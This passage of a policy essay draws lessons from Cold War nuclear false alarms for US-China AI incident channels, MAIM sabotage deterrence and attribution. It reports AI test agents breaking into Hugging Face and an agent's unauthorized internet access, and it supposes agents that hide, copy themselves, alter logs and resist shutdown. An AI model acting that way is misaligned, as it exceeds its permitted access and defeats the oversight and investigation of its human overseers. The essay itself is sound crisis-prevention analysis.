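Experts also disagree about whether this kind of incident belongs in such a channel. Triolo thinks the likely trigger for a notice would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to internet resources in either country. The Australian incident involved that kind of access, although Australia would be outside a channel between Washington and Beijing. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that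 standard, or under Karson and Koh's definition, the Australian incident would not have required a notice.

If the same agent had opened files on a Chinese government portal, how little harm it did might not have mattered much. Chinese officials could have seen an American company's software inside a state system, and for at least six weeks nobody in Washington could have explained it. An American denial without evidence would have counted for little, as it would during a missile alarm. Christopher LaRoche raised this possibility in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on November 15. He thought it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, and called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

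### Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own systems on July 20, a week after it ended. This was much quicker than in the Australian case, but too late for a warning to help stop the break-in.

If all the rules had applied, and OpenAI had used all the time they allowed, the first reports would have been due on these dates:

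| Rule | Latest date for a first report |
|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | July 23 |
| European code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 25 |
| California, 15 days | August 4 |

New York's law was not yet in effect. California's definition again probably excludes an intrusion that injured nobody, and it is debatable how far the European duty covers agents in a company's internal tests. The dates therefore show the fastest the rules could work.

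Even a notice on July 23 would have come ten days after the intrusion ended. It could still have helped a foreign government that had not yet decided whom to blame for the break-in, since tracing a cyberattack often takes weeks. None of the three designs would have produced a notice in time for a government that felt it had to respond within hours.

Both companies are American, so Washington might have had no reason to tell Beijing unless the intrusion affected Chinese users or systems. Karson and Koh's channel covers unintended cross-border effects, but someone would first have to establish that there were any. For the first week, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were involved.

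If the two governments adopt Triolo's trigger, they may have to report many minor intrusions and expose weaknesses in their companies' systems to a rival. If they instead wait for harm on the scale of a hospital shutdown, they could leave the channel unused during events like those of June and July. Karson and Koh propose three tiers of communication, which could allow for both routine notices about small intrusions and urgent ones about large emergencies.

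## What the nuclear record implies for AI crisis mechanisms

Before governments can decide which incidents an AI channel should cover, they need some idea of how a crisis over AI is likely to start. The Cold War record suggests an argument in four steps:

1. Nuclear planners put deliberate attack first.
2. The dangers on record came from error.
3. A crisis involving AI may also begin in error.
4. Governments should therefore build their AI crisis mechanisms for error as well as attack.

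The first step is true of budgets and war plans, although planners knew about false alarms and argued over them for twenty years. Protection against error tended to get lower priority when it cost money, as with Thule's tracking radars and NORAD's test center.

The second step is partly true automatically, because nobody launched a nuclear attack and so every warning of one had to be false. The most dangerous weeks, in October 1962, also began with deliberate decisions, Khrushchev's to send missiles to Cuba secretly and Kennedy's to blockade the island. The stray U-2 and the mistaken radar report from New Jersey were frightening because the two governments were already close to war. A more accurate version of the step would be that errors were most dangerous when a deliberate confrontation had made an attack believable.

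The third step has some direct evidence, since nobody is known to have told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Xiao warns that an erroneous warning, a misclassification or an unintended cyber operation by an AI system could look deliberate to the other side, which might have little time to tell the difference. Automated systems have raised false alarms before, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear stability, treats Petrov's as the most famous near-accident involving automation. But none of the AI incidents of 2026 is known to have brought two governments close to conflict. They show that an AI crisis could begin in error, but they are no basis for estimating how many will.

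The conclusion would hold even if deliberate attack were the larger danger, as long as error is a real risk and reducing it doesn't weaken deterrence too much.

### Attacks that never happened

The Cold War record cannot show how often deterrence worked, because a deterred attack leaves no event to count. Soviet leaders may never have wanted to attack. It is also possible that they would have attacked once a decade if American forces had looked weak, and that fear of retaliation stopped them every time. Either way, the record would contain a dozen technical scares and no nuclear attack. In the second case, the planners worried about the right danger and prevented it.

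This objection defeats the claim that near-misses prove planners prepared for the wrong danger. But cases are also missing on the other side, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war would have left few historians to describe it. The surviving record therefore contains only false alarms that did not lead to nuclear war.

A government also doesn't need to know how many attacks it has deterred before it fixes a bad test procedure. If a mistaken war and a deliberate one would be equally terrible, a safety measure is worth adopting, leaving aside its cost in money, when

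fall in the chance of a mistaken war > rise in the chance of a deliberate attack

Moving NORAD's software tests to separate computers left American forces just as able to retaliate, so the change could be judged without knowing how many attacks deterrence had prevented. Checking the sensors before starting the bombers' engines used a little of the warning time, which slightly reduced the ability to retaliate. Submarines could lower the risks of both accidental war and deliberate attack.

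Giving up launch on warning is harder to argue for, because the objection applies fully. Supporters of launch on warning believe that Soviet uncertainty about whether the United States would do it helped to prevent an attack, and the record of false alarms can't show that they are wrong.

Most of the measures proposed for AI incidents, like the test center, leave a country able to punish a deliberate attack. Examples include keeping test agents off the public internet and giving a foreign ministry a number to call. A promise to wait a week before responding to any cyberattack would be riskier, because an attacker could take advantage of the delay.

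### Where the comparison fails

Armed forces controlled nearly all the evidence in a nuclear false alarm. In June 1980, SAC officers could compare NORAD's message with sensor data on their own displays. In an AI incident, much of the evidence belongs to a company that may be investigating its own failure. Xiao calls the broader problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge while governments have the power to manage a crisis. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the proposal modeled on the maritime talks, would include industry representatives in its working groups. Companies might still hesitate to discuss their weaknesses in front of a rival government.

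A missile's known flight time limits how long a president can think, but it also means that a false alarm ends when the predicted time of impact passes, as happened off Oregon in 1979. An intrusion by an AI agent may finish before anyone notices it, or continue for months. Officials will often have much longer to decide than a president under missile attack, but a mistaken suspicion can also last much longer.

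Attribution is also harder with AI. Satellites can detect where a missile was launched, but an AI agent can run on rented computers in a country that has nothing to do with it. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, hotlines could help governments clarify who or what was responsible for an escalation. That works only if the government at the other end knows the answer. The proceedings add that in a world with three major military powers, one might gain by exploiting crisis communication between the other two.

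The largest difference is that an AI system might pursue a harmful aim of its own, which is neither a state attack nor a simple fault. The chip that failed in June 1980 did not react to the search for it, so NORAD could leave it running and wait for the error to recur. An agent trying to avoid shutdown might hide, copy itself or alter records of its actions, so leaving it running could be a serious mistake.

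An AI agent that can alter logs would also undermine comparisons of independent evidence. Two sensors rarely give the same false alarm by chance, but an agent that controls several computers could introduce the same error into all their logs. Investigators would need at least one record the agent could not have reached, such as network traffic stored by another company.

A truthful denial would not settle such a case either. A government can end a missile crisis by showing that it didn't order a launch and that no missile exists, but an agent may still be attacking after a government shows that it didn't order the attack. The two governments would then have a common problem, though. Xiao notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent in the Hugging Face incident.

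### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One well-known proposal for stability in AI relies on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that governments will fear any rival that is about to build superintelligence alone, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert interference in model training and escalating if necessary to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centers. Knowing this, no government would try to race ahead. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

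Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but MAIM threatens action before the danger arrives. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic that kept the Cold War peace. During the Cold War, neither side could gain much by striking first because the other had forces that could survive the strike, whereas MAIM depends on striking first.

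In an AI crisis, a false alarm would be a mistaken belief that a rival is surging ahead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives a hypothetical example. American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. The opposite error would be to miss an important new design until China already had superintelligence.

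The nuclear equivalent of Arnold's false alarm is a misperception, because the chips are real and only their purpose is in doubt. It resembles the KGB's search for signs of a Western attack more than the false alarm caused by NORAD's faulty computer chip. Officials would also have no predicted time of impact that could pass without an attack and show they were wrong.

Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for superintelligence. An intelligence agency recognizes 90 percent of the real bids but also mistakes 10 percent of ordinary projects for bids. Among 50 projects, it would raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about 84 percent of its alarms would be false. If inspections cut the 10 percent error rate to 1 percent, about 35 percent would be false. This is a good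 reason for the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, partly to protect data centers that merely run consumer services. It is also a reason not to carry out the threats before inspections exist.

A second kind of false alarm could occur if a government mistakes an accident in its own AI project for sabotage. Large training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty hardware or bad software. If two governments have threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, each has reason to suspect the other whenever one of its own projects fails. A cheap, faulty part could then cause an international dispute, as a 46-cent chip caused an alert in 1980.

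The first steps of sabotage would do far less harm than a nuclear strike. A spoiled training run wastes money and time, and a government that sabotaged the wrong project could stop there. But according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

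Critics also doubt that anyone could tell when to act. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a country could enlarge its projects so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. One proposed red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without people. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argued that this process might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia.

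Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several of these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to a mistaken attack, but argue that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They propose to reduce it through agreed steps of escalation, inspections and continuing talks about red lines. They think recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a somewhat vague red line can still deter. They also reject the comparison with retaliation, because MAIM works by disabling a project, as in the efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

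Some of this is convincing. Governments will spy on each other's AI projects whatever doctrine they adopt, and frightened ones may consider sabotage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game between the United States and China. In its simplest, one-round version, each side does best by sabotaging the other, although both economies would grow more if they cooperated. But that result depends on assumed payoffs and a single round. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish or reward past behavior, which the paper's later models begin to include.

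Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is weaker on attribution. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questions whether a victim could identify the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can attribute it. But they also want early sabotage to signal to a country that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage is a poor signal because the victim doesn't know who sent it or which line they crossed, and may mistake it for an accident or blame the wrong country.

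Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with an unregulated race in which states attack whenever they are frightened enough. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would make a preventive attack seem necessary. He proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies harder to harm.

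*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) borrows more directly from nuclear strategy. It proposes making the AI industry resilient and preparing defenses against a rival's new weapons, so that the United States could avoid disaster without having to win the race. The reasoning resembles Albert Wohlstetter's case for forces that could survive an attack. But resilience would do little against a superintelligence powerful enough to overcome it, the case that most worries Hendrycks and his colleagues.

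Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months. This is the product of a 70 percent chance that China would expect to become almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then cause such a delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The figures are one analyst's judgments, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is more likely than not.

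### An AI agent disables a hospital

Suppose a hospital in one country loses its patient records and scheduling system overnight and has to turn ambulances away. By morning, investigators have traced the commands to an AI agent on computers in a rival country. Kyle Chan used a hospital shutdown as an example of harm serious enough for a US-China notice, so almost anyone would probably consider this case serious enough too. But at least six explanations fit the trace.

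| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival government ordered an attack | Months of preparation, similar access to military or power networks, intercepted orders | Intelligence agencies |
| Criminals or terrorists misused the agent | A ransom demand, a false account, instructions that name the hospital | The AI company and police |
| The agent went beyond an innocent task | A real assignment, such as a security test, that didn't include the hospital | The AI company and its customer |
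| The agent pursued a harmful aim | No order to attack, attempts to hide, copy itself or resist shutdown | The AI company and the owners of other affected computers |
| A third country staged the incident | Hijacked computers, with control signals from elsewhere | Network operators and other governments |
| The hospital's own system failed | A fault that began before the agent arrived | The hospital |

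The location of the computers is weaker evidence of a deliberate attack than it seems. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government would hide its part in three attacks out of four, while a malfunctioning agent would be traced to its home country nine times out of ten. If attack and malfunction were the only explanations considered and seemed equally likely at first, the trace would lower the chance of an attack from 50 percent to about 22 percent. This reasoning has the same weakness as Petrov's belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles, because a government that expected its victim to reason this way could leave an obvious trail on purpose.

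*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises at RAND in which participants played senior American officials responding to a massive cyberattack. At first, nobody could attribute the attack. About a week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's networks. They wanted "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else. Each exercise lasted two hours and used an invented attack, so the results cannot predict what real officials would do, but they suggest that a wrong attribution could lead directly to a wrong response.

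The victim's government should therefore write before it knows the cause. A first message might read:

> At 02:10 UTC, computers at the attached addresses in your country sent commands that disabled a hospital in ours. We do not know who or what directed them. Please preserve all records from these computers, find out whether the activity is continuing, and stop it if you can. Our technical contact is available now. We will write again at 06:00 UTC. This message does not assign responsibility.

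The other government should confirm receipt at once, even if it knows nothing. Its first substantive reply should go beyond a bare denial and tell the victim which other systems the agent reached and whether the agent has stopped.

Meanwhile, the hospital can switch to paper records and network operators can block the addresses without first settling who is to blame. A retaliatory cyberattack can't be justified until that is settled, and it wouldn't restore the patient records.

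### Five design rules

The nuclear cases suggest five rules for AI incidents. Some already appear in proposals for AI, and others are inferences from the Cold War record.

| Rule | Nuclear case | Basis for applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate tests from live systems | Simulated attack on NORAD's displays, 1979 | Inference |
| Separate assessment from response | SAC's alert on a false message, 1980 | Inference from Hart and Goldwater's advice on NORAD |
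| Report early without admitting fault | India's stray missile, 2022 | Ruhl, Karson and Koh, and Godek and Elmgren propose parts of it |
| Rehearse ambiguous cases | Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted response plans; the stress on ambiguity is inference |
| Delay irreversible steps | Bombers that needed a second order, 1950s | Frelinger and Mueller favor keeping options open; the specific rule is inference |

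AI developers already test agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off outside networks. NORAD's experience after November 1979 suggests that a rule or a software setting is weak protection. The most dangerous AI tests could run on machines as isolated from live systems as those in NORAD's later test center, with a copy of whatever part of the internet the agent needs. The copy would be less realistic, so developers would probably miss some faults.

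**Assessment should be separate from response.** Hart and Goldwater recommended this for NORAD. For AI incidents, the office that establishes what an agent did should not belong to the military command that would retaliate, or to the trade officials who might want to use the incident in a negotiation. The company that built the agent should supply evidence but shouldn't be the only judge of it. Separation slows the response because one office has to explain its findings to another, but an AI incident will usually allow more time than a missile attack.

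**An AI agreement should let states report incidents early without admitting fault.** After India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it could have telephoned Pakistan before knowing the cause. The 1971 accidents agreement depended on a judgment about the risk of nuclear war. An AI agreement could use the simpler trigger that Paul Triolo expects, which is evidence of unauthorized access by an AI agent.

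Godek and Elmgren propose adding a consultation after each incident, so the first notice could leave questions of blame until then. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so officials should have a correction ready. Hawaii's emergency agency did not have one when it sent a false missile alert in 2018.

**Rehearsing ambiguous cases.** A joint exercise could have exposed the communication gap that kept Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch from reaching Russian radar crews. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for communication protocols to be in place before countries deploy autonomous weapons, because an accident that looked like aggression would be very hard to de-escalate. Kitsch Liao told VOA that governments should do "this homework before paying a terrible price".

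In the RAND exercises, the players eventually learned who was responsible. A harder version would withhold the answer and give each government different evidence, some of it wrong. Organizers should also announce the exercise to the other side and label its messages clearly so that nobody mistakes it for a real crisis. Able Archer was an exercise, and Hawaii's false alert began as a drill.

In an AI incident, governments can often disconnect computers, cancel passwords and restore backups on weak evidence because they can undo these steps later, just as SAC could recall its bombers after takeoff. They should wait for much better evidence before taking irreversible steps, such as destroying equipment, publicly accusing a government or retaliating.

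Waiting is more dangerous if an agent is copying itself to new computers, since each hour may make it harder to stop. Disconnecting the affected machines would still be the obvious first step. But if the agent had spread to a data center in a rival country that refused to disconnect it, the only quick way to stop it might be an attack that the rival would see as an act of war. Leaders would then have to choose between risking war and leaving the agent running, a choice no one faced when a warning computer malfunctioned.
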